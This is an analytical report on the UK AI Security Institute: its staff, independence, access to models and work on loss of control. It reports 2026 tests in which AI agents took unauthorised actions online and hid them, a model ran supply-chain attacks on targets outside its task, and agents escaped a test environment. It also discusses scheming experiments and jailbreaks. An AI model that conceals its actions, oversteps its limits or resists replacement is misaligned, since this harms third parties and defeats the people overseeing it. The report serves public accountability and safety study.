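The last step is to compare the result with the company's own figures. If a developer reports that its model completed only a tenth of a set of dangerous biology tasks, someone who has prepared such figures inside a company would know to ask whether the safeguards were on, because a model that refuses to answer may still be able to do the task. They would also ask whether the company tested the version it plans to release, how many attempts it allowed and who chose the tasks. Two companies may also mean different things when they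 call a model safe. In November 2026 a committee of MPs found that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

Some of this work does not require former company staff. Under Davies, the red team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. But the institute's researchers are not told how the leading models are trained, so they rely partly on what colleagues remember from earlier jobs, and that knowledge goes out of date. By the autumn of 2026, Leung had been away from OpenAI for about three years and Irving away from DeepMind for almost as long. An institute that wants current knowledge has to keep hiring from the companies and managing the conflicts of interest that new recruits bring.

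Even good testers cannot prove that a model is safe. Irving said in January 2025 that the science was too weak to rule out every risk. He added that some experiments that would give more confidence could only take place at the companies, at least with the access the institute then had.

### Assumptions that could come with the staff

A safety team at a developer usually examines the company's next model and advises whether it is ready for release. Researchers who bring that habit into government may treat AI risk as a series of separate decisions about finished models. They could miss dangers that build up across models, such as several companies shortening their safety work because each fears a rival will launch first.

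The institute's early public statements fit this pattern to some extent. In November 2024 Leung and Ilott wrote that evaluations gave governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when, and how to intervene". Under this approach, a government tests models before deciding whether to act. If the tests are as limited as Irving said, a government that waits for a clear failure may wait too long. But Ilott was a career official, so the joint statement is poor evidence that the idea came from OpenAI. Testing models one at a time also suits any government that has access to models but little power over how companies develop them.

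The MPs' committee instead proposed a separate regulator with the power to pause high-risk training, so that the government could act before there was a finished model to test. The institute would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide which risks were acceptable. The committee also noted that the institute's work depends on attracting talent and on companies cooperating voluntarily.

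Staff hired from AI labs could also bring a trust in voluntary cooperation, but in Britain the politicians adopted it first. Sunak made his voluntary arrangement with the companies eleven months before Irving started work. Irving later told TIME that the institute would ask for model weights again, "more intensely", if it needed them. Leung told the magazine that a public body should make the important decisions about AI, and that only governments had the legitimacy to do so.

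Mint reports that many other staff would like more government intervention and talk privately about their worries over new systems, although strict non-disclosure agreements bind them. The column gives no names or numbers. If it is right, the institute's public restraint reflects what officials are allowed to say more than what former company researchers believe.

Irving gave his reasons for moving in 2024. He had come to think that safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, and that every existing method had important problems to solve before anyone could rely on it. In *Why I joined AISI*, he wrote that market forces put the companies under "constant pressure to prioritise speed over caution", and that governments could help them coordinate on safer choices. He was also uneasy about his old job, because safety research at a company can make AI safer but also help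 the company build more powerful AI sooner. He found that hard to live with day to day, even where he thought the work was justified.

These are the views of someone who left partly because he doubted how the industry worked. At the institute he worked mostly on safety cases for loss of control. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. It can demand more of a developer than an ordinary test, because the developer has to show why the system is safe, whereas a tester who finds nothing wrong may have missed the problem.

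Irving kept some beliefs that a critic of the companies might question. He wrote that most of their leaders and employees "mean well", and that researchers would probably find good technical solutions if they had enough time. A tester who trusts the companies' intentions may assume that a result was left out by mistake when a company is hiding it. Irving's essay was also a recruitment appeal on the institute's website, so he was unlikely to attack companies whose cooperation the institute needed. The essay shows that he did not simply accept the companies' approach, but it can't show how he handled a disagreement with DeepMind over a particular test.

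His next job is better evidence, because he no longer needed the companies' permission to see their models. Irving left the institute in 2026 for family reasons, moved back to the San Francisco Bay Area and co-founded a nonprofit to work on alignment. He could presumably have returned to a company for much more money. The nonprofit's founding announcement, *Sequent*, argues that before anyone trains an AI far more capable than people, the companies' experimental research is unlikely to give enough confidence that things will go well. A new organisation that needs donors has an interest in calling existing work inadequate, but the criticism matches what he had written two years earlier while in government. The nonprofit has since changed its name, and *Resolution (fka Sequent)* lists researchers from the institute's Alignment Team among its founders. The institute therefore lost its chief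 scientist and several researchers who shared his doubts about the companies' methods.

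## What the UK institute has said about loss of control

The UK government had raised the risk of loss of control before Geoffrey Irving or Jade Leung led the institute's technical work. Its *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, written for the Bletchley summit in autumn 2023, warned that the abilities of leading models "may be greater than we have been able to assess" and had arrived sooner than officials expected. The paper discussed loss of control alongside misuse and harm to society. It said people might hand more and more decisions to AI systems until taking them back became impractical, or a system might work to gain influence and avoid correction. It acknowledged that many experts thought this very unlikely.

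The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union signed at the summit, warned of "unintended issues of control". That November the government published *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which listed loss of control among four priorities for the new institute's tests.

Irving was still at DeepMind when these documents came out. Leung had left OpenAI during 2023, but the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* dates her appointment as chief technology officer to the spring of 2024. Other people with company experience, such as Paul Christiano, were already advising the taskforce and may have influenced the wording. But the companies also warned ministers directly, so ministers would have heard the warning even if the institute had hired only civil servants. Sunak told The New York Times that at the Downing Street meeting in May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic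 and Google DeepMind said AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace "surprising even to them".

In the institute's first published tests, in April 2024, its staff examined publicly available models in four areas: hacking, chemistry and biology, the strength of safeguards, and "autonomous systems", meaning how well a model can carry out long tasks by itself. A model would need some of that last ability to escape anyone's control, but a model that can work alone for hours may still do exactly what its operator asked. The tests therefore measured whether loss of control was becoming possible, and gave little evidence of whether any model would tend to escape control.

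Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year* (November 2024) opened with the summit's conclusion that powerful AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". To support this warning, it also cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, a company the institute tested. Hassabis wanted governments to take the risks as seriously as other global problems. The AI Security Institute urged countries to agree in advance which harms worried them and how to detect those harms. This shared standard of evidence would not limit what a company could build.

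### From "Safety" to "Security"

Loss of control became less prominent on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the institute at the Munich Security Conference. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected risks "with security implications". Its examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which involve a person using AI to do harm. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

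The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* warned against taking the new name literally. The American group compared focusing only on misuse to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. It said people will probably delegate more decisions to AI as it improves, so a malfunction in a power grid or financial market could be disastrous even if nobody intended harm.

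But nothing in the announcement required the institute to stop studying loss of control. It excluded two subjects by name, bias and freedom of speech, and Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". Ministers initiated the new approach, and there is no public sign that the institute's researchers asked for it. The ministers had just returned from an international AI summit in Paris and wanted to present AI as a source of growth that the government could keep secure.

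The AI Security Institute's research agenda, published later in 2025, supports Kyle's assurance. It begins with the same subjects as the February announcement (hacking, chemical and biological risks, and criminal misuse) but also covers autonomous systems and has separate programmes on alignment and control. Control researchers assume that alignment may have failed and look for ways to stop the system from doing damage, for example by having a weaker but trusted model check its work.

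This part of the agenda probably owes more to staff than to ministers. Alignment had been Irving's field at DeepMind, and a minister who cared only about criminals and hostile states would have had little reason to fund it. So by the middle of 2025 the subject was less visible in ministers' announcements but had a secure place in the institute's research. The institute says in the agenda that it cannot publish its full research aims because the work is sensitive, so outsiders can't tell how much of the budget each subject received.

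### A dispute over the evidence

Not all of the institute's researchers found the evidence for loss of control convincing. In July 2025 Christopher Summerfield, one of its research directors, and colleagues published *Lessons from a Chimp*, a paper on whether AI systems "scheme", or secretly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. Many accounts of how people might lose control of AI depend on scheming, because a system that hides its aims could pass every safety test.

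In the paper, Summerfield and his colleagues compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers at the time reported that chimpanzees seemed to hold conversations in sign language. One of the researchers, the psychologist Herbert Terrace, then reviewed video of his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and found that Nim was largely copying his teachers' signs or responding to their prompts. Summerfield and his colleagues argue that the ape researchers were too ready to see human traits in apes, relied too much on striking anecdotes and had no strong theory of what they were looking for. They see the same weaknesses in studies of scheming.

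A typical experiment of this kind gives a model a goal and then lets it discover that its operators plan to replace it. If the model tries to stop them in 10 runs out of 100, it may be protecting itself, taking its instruction to pursue the goal too literally, or continuing the kind of story the scenario resembles. If it resists just as often when nobody has given it a goal, an overly literal reading of the instruction can't be the explanation. A transcript shows that a model can behave this way, but researchers need comparisons like that to work out why.

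The paper calls for better experiments on scheming. It does not conclude that scheming is impossible or that governments should ignore it. This is compatible with Irving's work on safety cases, since a person can think a danger is serious and the current evidence for it is poor. The paper shows that the institute employed people who did not accept every alarming result, and some of the research it criticises came from Anthropic. Summerfield made much of his career at Oxford, so the paper is better evidence of disagreement among the institute's research leaders than among former company staff. It was published under its authors' names, and neither the institute nor a minister adopted it as the official view.

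### What ministers said, and the Trends Report

Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, brought loss of control back into official speech in his annual threat update on 16 October 2025. In remarks quoted in a House of Lords Library briefing, he warned of future risks from autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". He said he was not predicting "Hollywood movie scenarios", but MI5, GCHQ and the institute should already be thinking about the problem. McCallum had no career at an AI company, and his service does not need a developer's permission to do its main work. His warning therefore makes it harder to argue that only people from the companies took loss of control seriously.

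An MP or peer then put McCallum's wording to the government in a written question. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied on 17 December that "many experts" took the possibility seriously and that it "warrants close attention", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a copy of the parliamentary record. He said the institute's role was to build an evidence base so that the government could understand the risk. In February 2026 Narayan was asked how his department defined loss of control and whether other departments used the same definition. His answer of 5 March, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opened with nearly the same sentences but left out "warrants close attention".

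Narayan attributed the concern to experts on both occasions, which let him acknowledge it without stating how likely the government itself thought it was. This attribution is more informative than the one missing phrase, which is weak evidence because officials often reuse and trim old answers.

In December 2025 the institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a public summary of two years of tests, with a chapter on loss of control. In that chapter, the institute reported that models' success rate on simplified versions of the steps needed to copy themselves to another computer had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. These figures measure ability on tasks that researchers set and don't show that a model had tried to copy itself unprompted.

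Much of the publicity focused on the report's more reassuring findings. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* led with the finding that companies' safeguards were getting stronger. The institute's testers had once needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, and now needed hours, though they still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. Narayan told Computer Weekly that the report put "evidence, not speculation" at the centre of policy and would help Britain "unlock" the benefits of AI for growth. The report also warned about self-copying, but the minister spoke mostly about the improved safeguards. A reader who knew the institute only through ministers would have thought it less worried about loss of control than its chapter on the subject suggests.

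### Three results about company models

In 2026 the institute began publishing more specific and more worrying results about named, unreleased models. Three of these results relate to loss of control, some more directly than others.

In April the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic was withholding from the public. Testers asked it to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step exercise running from first entry to complete takeover. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the exercise, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no security staff defending the network, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended organisation.

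The institute had told the model to attack, so the test measured skill, not disobedience. That skill matters for loss of control because a system that did act against its operators would be more dangerous if it could also break into other computers. The result is weak evidence of the institute's independence. Anthropic had supplied the model and had already said that its hacking ability was too dangerous for general release, so the finding supported the company's account. Ministers liked the arrangement too. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of "only a handful of organisations" to have had Mythos and a later Anthropic model, Fable, before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister offered that access as proof that Britain was not "a bystander".

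The July runs bear more directly on loss of control. AI agents that the institute was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Eastern Eye, in an account of recent tests that seems to describe these runs, lists attempted cyber attacks, fake identities and efforts by the agents to hide what they had done, all without instructions to do so. The concealment matters most because it removes the record that operators would need to correct an agent that takes a forbidden shortcut.

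*Lessons from a Chimp* gives reasons for caution here. An agent may invent an identity because a website requires a name to open an account, and calling this deception is already an interpretation. However, these agents acted on real websites, so the behaviour was not confined to a laboratory scenario that contained hints of what the researchers hoped to see.

The companies had little reason to dispute the July findings, because they were disclosing similar episodes themselves. That month, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Eastern Eye presents the institute's results as useful to developers who want stronger safeguards.

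The September test combined the strengths of the other two by measuring how often a model did something harmful that nobody had asked for. The Next Web, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), reported that the institute had run an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation with the company's filters against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) against targets outside its assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs.

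Because the filters were off, these figures describe the underlying model, not the product that customers use. A model that suspects it is in a simulation might treat an attack as harmless because nothing is real, or it might behave unusually well because it thinks it is being tested. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol helps because the same uncertainty applies to both models, though the newer one may be better at recognising a test.

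OpenAI had already said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached "Critical", the top level on OpenAI's own scale of hacking ability. That rating covers what a model can do when someone directs it, while the institute's figures concern a model attacking targets nobody chose, which looks worse to customers. Of the three results, this one best meets the test of a published finding that a company would not welcome. Yet OpenAI had allowed the examination, apparently with its filters off, so it cannot have been determined to prevent bad news.

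The timing was convenient for both OpenAI and the government. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* reported that early in September a Cabinet Office spokesperson defended Britain's record by saying the institute had tested Astra before its public release. The figures came out on 28 September, after OpenAI had begun releasing the model to customers. For more than two weeks, the public knew that the institute had tested the model but not how the model had behaved. The institute may have needed the time to check its results, or to give OpenAI a chance to fix the problem, which is normal practice when researchers find a security flaw.

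It is unclear whether Anthropic or OpenAI read the institute's findings before publication. A company can reasonably ask to check a draft for errors and for details that would help an attacker, but it could also use that review to argue for gentler wording. If the institute routinely stated who had seen a draft and what changes they requested, readers could judge how much the review mattered.

### MPs ask whether voluntary promises are enough

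The summer's incidents led Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, to write to Narayan on 4 September 2026 about the Hugging Face attack. In the letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what companies had to report after such an incident and how confident the government was in their pre-release tests. She also asked whether the companies' voluntary commitments "remain sufficient" or whether ministers were considering legal requirements, a question the institute could not answer with its tests.

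The government had been avoiding that choice for two years. In December 2025 LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* said that competing priorities had delayed the binding rules Labour promised before the 2024 election. That month more than 100 parliamentarians backed a campaign for stricter rules, and the science department replied that AI was already regulated and that its framework could keep pace, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. That framework relied on existing regulators, each responsible for its own sector. It may work for a bank or a hospital that uses AI, but it doesn't obviously give anyone the job of deciding whether a company may train a system that its own staff might be unable to control.

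Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, gave MPs no clearer answer at first. When the Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey asked him in September about a report that Anthropic had withheld a model from the institute, Burnham agreed that AI posed "risks to our national security" and added that it could also help keep people safe. He had given Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table, which raised the subject's standing but did not settle the policy. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that wanted to lead on AI rules but was struggling to agree how far they should go and which risks they should address. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder.

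The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, praised the institute's work but warned that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee that a company would hand over a new model before release, report an incident, or act when the institute's assessment was worse than the company's own. Seven of the committee's eleven MPs belonged to the governing party, so the government could not easily dismiss the criticism as opposition politics.

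That last case shows most clearly that the institute lacks legal backing. Suppose its testers find that a model attacks unauthorised targets in 29% of runs, and the company replies that its filters reduce the danger to an acceptable level. The institute can publish its figure and explain why it disagrees, but it cannot delay the launch, and no law sets the figure at which a launch becomes unacceptable. The committee counted ten such gaps, including no legal right of access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt a model's deployment.

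### The directors' letter of November 2026

The institute's strongest statement on loss of control came eleven days after the committee's report, in a four-page letter from de Zoete and Burnikell to Burnham dated 29 November. His office published it the next day as he gave evidence to MPs. The directors wrote that AI could improve faster than people's capacity to supervise and correct it, and that serious harm might follow, but stressed that they were "highly uncertain". Their main reason was the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. They thought this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months" because companies increasingly use their current models to develop the next ones, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

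If AI did most of the research, new models might arrive faster than people could test them. Developers would also understand each model less well than they understand present ones, because no person would have made its design choices. The letter added that signs of self-improvement might appear only after it had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. This is a serious difficulty for an institute that measures first and lets ministers decide afterwards, because the easiest time to intervene may have passed before the measurements are convincing.

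The institute had found that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it was doubling in less than five months, and the strongest models since then had improved faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. A model that can complete a one-hour task today could complete an eight-hour task in two years if the length doubled every eight months, and a task of nearly 28 hours if it doubled every five. These projections assume the trend continues, and progress in hacking may not mean equal progress in AI research. They still help to explain why officials who had been cautious in March were alarmed by November.

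The directors' least hedged claim was that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" they would be adequate for much more capable systems. This went well beyond Narayan's earlier statement, because the directors gave the institute's own belief, whereas the minister had cited how seriously many experts took the subject.

Neither signatory had worked for a frontier AI developer, and Irving had left by then, so it would be hard to attribute the letter to leaders who brought an exaggerated fear of catastrophe from the labs. But such leaders may still have influenced it. The claim about safety techniques closely resembles Irving's 2024 statement that every existing method had important problems to solve. The directors could have picked up his view from colleagues he had hired, or reached the same conclusion from the institute's tests.

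Events explain the timing better than a change of staff does. The previous week, a cyber attack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham told MPs that the attackers appeared to have used AI tools. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times' judgement that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" for Burnham when he took office, and journalist Tom Ough's view that it took the attack and the letter to get him "truly exercised". The attack made politicians ready to listen, although an attack by people using AI is misuse, a different problem from AI that its operators cannot control.

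Prime Minister Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and to Hassabis on Saturday 28 November, the day before the date on the letter. The calls do not show that either man influenced the text, which ran to four pages on a technical subject and had probably been in preparation for more than a day. But the letter did draw on the industry's warnings. According to UA.News, it mentioned that several authorities and AI companies believed the technology might already be crossing safety thresholds. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reported that on the Monday, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the next stage of its newest model's development by six weeks to strengthen its safety. Anthropic therefore had no evident reason to resent the letter.

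10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* states that Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, so publishing it was also not an act of defiance towards ministers. His language was stronger than the letter's. The letter described what "could" happen and noted high uncertainty, while Burnham told MPs that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". He wanted to lead the G20 group of large economies on AI in 2027, and an expert warning was useful to him, just as a security institute was useful to Kyle in February 2025. In both cases the institute's public emphasis moved in the direction the government of the day preferred.

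### Has the institute ever asked for binding rules?

Publishing the Astra figures revealed something uncomfortable about a company's model. Asking Parliament to forbid the release of such a model would be different, because it would put the institute in conflict with any developer that wanted to release one. The institute is not known to have recommended binding rules in its own name. Press accounts of the November letter quote its warnings at length, but none mentions a request for legislation.

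Burnham's response also included no new duties for developers. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI and proposed four principles for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact": human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and use of AI for the public good. He asked the companies to be "transparent and responsible" and offered them the institute's help with evaluation. The bill he promised to pass would tighten cyber security rules for data centres, IT providers and essential services such as hospitals and water companies. As the government describes it, the bill would not oblige OpenAI or Anthropic to show the institute a model.

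The institute's work on standards is the closest it has come to making rules. Downing Street said it would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. A standard can define, for instance, how many attempts a test must include or what counts as a dangerous result. Standards are not binding by themselves, but a later law could require companies to meet them, which would give the people who wrote them great influence over the law.

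The AI Security Institute's legal position explains much of this restraint. It is part of a government department and describes its purpose as informing governments "so they can keep the public safe". British civil servants do not usually campaign in public for laws that ministers have not decided to propose. Staff may have recommended binding rules in private advice, so readers cannot tell from the published documents what they wanted.

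Outside groups disagree about whether the institute should become a regulator. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants it to be an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards, and LabourList's article also proposes it for that role because of its expertise. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* favours making the institute independent of the department but not a regulator, since enforcement would threaten its standing as "a trusted, independent technical body". A company might well share less with testers who could fine it, but the institute could still recommend rules and leave another body to enforce them. Central banks and public health agencies regularly advise on laws that they will not administer.

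Deference to the companies does not fully explain the institute's silence on rules, because by November at least one company head had said more. Amodei had published an essay that month with principles for AI legislation, including risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The institute could have endorsed all of these without offending Anthropic, though it might have offended Anthropic's rivals. But its directors would have gone further in public than a government that had still not introduced the bill it promised in 2024.

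## Models withheld from the UK institute in September 2026

No law requires a company to give the UK institute access to its models, so the institute can lose access without warning. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting the institute test it first, although the institute had tested an earlier version's hacking ability in April. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time the institute had been left out of Anthropic's pre-release tests. The model had relaxed safeguards and was available only to approved partners. Anthropic had reportedly let similar American organisations examine it.

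On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which handles cyber security policy for the president. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* treated the request as covering the models launched that week.

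The institute had still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. The institute's director, De Zoete, pointed this out that month in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee. He also wrote that Anthropic had made clear when it launched Mythos 5.1 that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". MPs learned from this that Anthropic had not singled out the institute, but not why it had excluded foreign organisations. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had given the institute no explanation.

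Byrne had already complained about the institute's openness. In a letter to de Zoete on 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), he wrote that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to the committee's request for a meeting. He did not mention access to models.

The White House made the request because it wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared their models with partners, a senior US official told Politico (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A model that is good at finding software flaws can help a government fix its own systems before an attacker finds the same flaws, so Britain also has a reason to want early access. In October, Narayan said that two government pilots using such models had helped find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities, according to The Tribune's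 *Build machines that serve us*.

The official also said that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". This appears to conflict with the institute's earlier access to Mythos and Astra, unless American testers had finished testing those models early enough for the British to see them before release. Bloomberg called the request a change of policy. The request was consistent with the US government's wider tightening of control over access to new models. Earlier in 2026 the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, and by July the White House was dictating which companies could use new models, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

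### What is confirmed, and whether access returned

Anthropic's announcement confirmed that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, and de Zoete acknowledged that the institute did not have it. Reports of the White House request rely on two or three unnamed people. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Neither company has publicly confirmed the request.

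It is less certain that the request caused Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presents this as fact, while Stan wrote only that Anthropic "appears to have agreed". Politico's report came more than three weeks after the launch, and the date of the request is not public. But Anthropic said in its announcement that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to widen access, so U.S. officials were already involved. It is also unconfirmed that the institute missed Opus 5.5 or the two GPT-6 models.

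The institute has probably regained at least some access. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, announced that the institute was testing "the latest generation of models". He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Google was not among the companies in the reported request. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted that he did not specify all the models, so it is unclear whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

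When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country using someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but that he was "very confident" the institute would be able to test the newest models.

### Skill and permission

The institute did not get Mythos 5.1 in September because access depended on being American. Its testers were as skilled as they had been in August, but neither their experience at the companies nor a budget far larger than the US centre's got them the model.

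Skilled testers can learn more from a model, but a company, or a government with influence over it, decides whether they get the model at all, which version, and how long before launch. Even a former OpenAI researcher who is very good at spotting misleading test results can't apply that skill to a model they have never seen. In November, 10 Downing Street announced that Burnham was offering the institute's expertise to other countries, but Britain can't promise them access to an American company's unreleased model.

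Once a company sells a model to the public, the institute can presumably test the version customers use without special permission. But that version usually has the company's safeguards switched on, and the public is already exposed to any flaw the testers find. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* reports that the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed before release. If the institute had first seen GPT-5 on launch day, users could have exploited those weaknesses until OpenAI fixed them. The institute could not test Mythos 5.1 this way because it had no public version.

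The AI Security Institute can also study open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It reports on its website that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are about as good at cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the institute had to rely on open-weight models, its knowledge of the most dangerous hacking abilities would be roughly four to seven months out of date. The length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling in less than five months, so the newest closed models could handle tasks about twice as long as the open-weight models could.

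The institute may be allowed to test a model without being told everything about it. The New York Times reported that the institute gets no information about training, but CyberScoop reported that companies gave British and American government researchers access to models, training data and classifiers, the filters that screen a model's requests and answers. Both accounts could be accurate if, for instance, a company shared the data for one filter but kept the main model's training secret.

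Knowing how a model was trained can help explain its behaviour. On 4 August 2026 the institute reported that AI agents looking for software vulnerabilities had taken 19 unauthorised actions in 122 runs. Of these, 17 involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian report on the White House request. A former company researcher might suspect that training had rewarded Mythos 5 for finishing tasks by any available route. To check, the researcher would need to know which tasks Anthropic had used and how it had scored them. Without those records, testers could still change the instructions and repeat the runs, which would show when the behaviour occurs but give much weaker evidence of its cause.

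### What the access agreements promise

CEPA reports that the institute has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, under which the companies have shared models before release. The agreements are voluntary. De Zoete told MPs that the institute had "long-standing arrangements" to test models from major developers, but those arrangements did not get it access to Mythos 5.1. Either Anthropic had never promised to share every model, or it could set the promise aside when the US government objected.

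The US centre's formal arrangements are similar. In 2024 its predecessor signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI setting up a framework for access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The US centre's advantage in September came from being part of the American government, and there is no sign that it had negotiated a better contract.

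It is unclear what the British agreements allow the institute to publish. The institute has announced "a new research MOU" (memorandum of understanding) with Google DeepMind. The title suggests joint research rather than a duty to supply each new model for testing. The terms that would matter most for independence are whether a company can delay or veto a finding, and whether the institute can publish results on a model the company decides not to release. The institute has published unwelcome results about Mythos 5 and Astra by name, so the terms can't prohibit publishing all such results. But readers can't tell whether the institute had a right to publish them or needed the companies' consent.

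### Could fear of losing access soften the findings?

British officials had decided in 2023 that they needed to stay on good terms with the AI companies. A tester who fears losing access to the next model might choose milder words without being asked to.

The institute published its figures on Mythos 5 on 4 August 2026, and four weeks later Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without showing it to the institute. No report has linked the two events, and a rule about nationality explains the exclusion better than retaliation does. Anthropic excluded every organisation outside the United States, including those that had never criticised it, and the reported White House request also covered OpenAI. Still, the timing could look like punishment for candour. Officials at the institute may have wondered about it, and that alone could make them more careful.

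Even if they did become more careful, the institute still published its figures on Astra's unrequested attacks. It did so on 28 September, four days after Politico's report, which was a risky time to embarrass OpenAI, one of the two companies whose models the institute stood to lose. The directors' November letter on loss of control is weaker evidence of courage, because it criticised no company by name and the institute had probably regained access by then.

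Fear of losing access seems to have had more influence on how the government talked about the dispute itself. In its September statement, the government stressed that the institute continued to "work closely" with the US government and with both companies. It did not object to the White House request or acknowledge that the institute had lost anything. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. This tact is normal in diplomacy and may have helped get the decision reversed, but MPs who relied on official statements would have struggled to learn that there was a problem.

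Outsiders would struggle to detect softened or unpublished findings without knowing which models the institute had tested. In January 2026 an MP or peer asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access that Google DeepMind gave it to Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament. Yet ministers and their spokespeople have since publicised the institute's access to Mythos, Fable, Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. The public therefore tends to learn from journalists, rather than the government, when the institute has not been given access.

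The September dispute also gave the institute a reason to stay on good terms with the White House. If the White House can block access to American models, British officials have an incentive to avoid findings that would embarrass it, such as evidence that an American review missed a serious danger. There is no sign so far that the institute has held back such a finding.

### Trust between former colleagues

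Supporters of hiring from the companies can reply that the testers' skill affects whether a company permits tests. Testers given an unreleased model could leak the company's secrets or cause a scandal by misunderstanding a result, and the company may accept that risk more readily with people it has worked with before. De Zoete wrote that the institute's "trusted relationships" made its tests possible, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up the institute, told CEPA that it owed its success to early political will, freedom to operate, funding and "attracting top talent".

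This is plausible, and good testers are useful to the companies. Xander Davies of the red team told The New York Times that developers "actually strengthen their system with us". This helps a company only if the testers can find flaws its own staff missed, so the institute's skill gives companies a reason to grant permission. But Davies did not come from a developer, so the institute does not need to hire from the companies to be useful to them.

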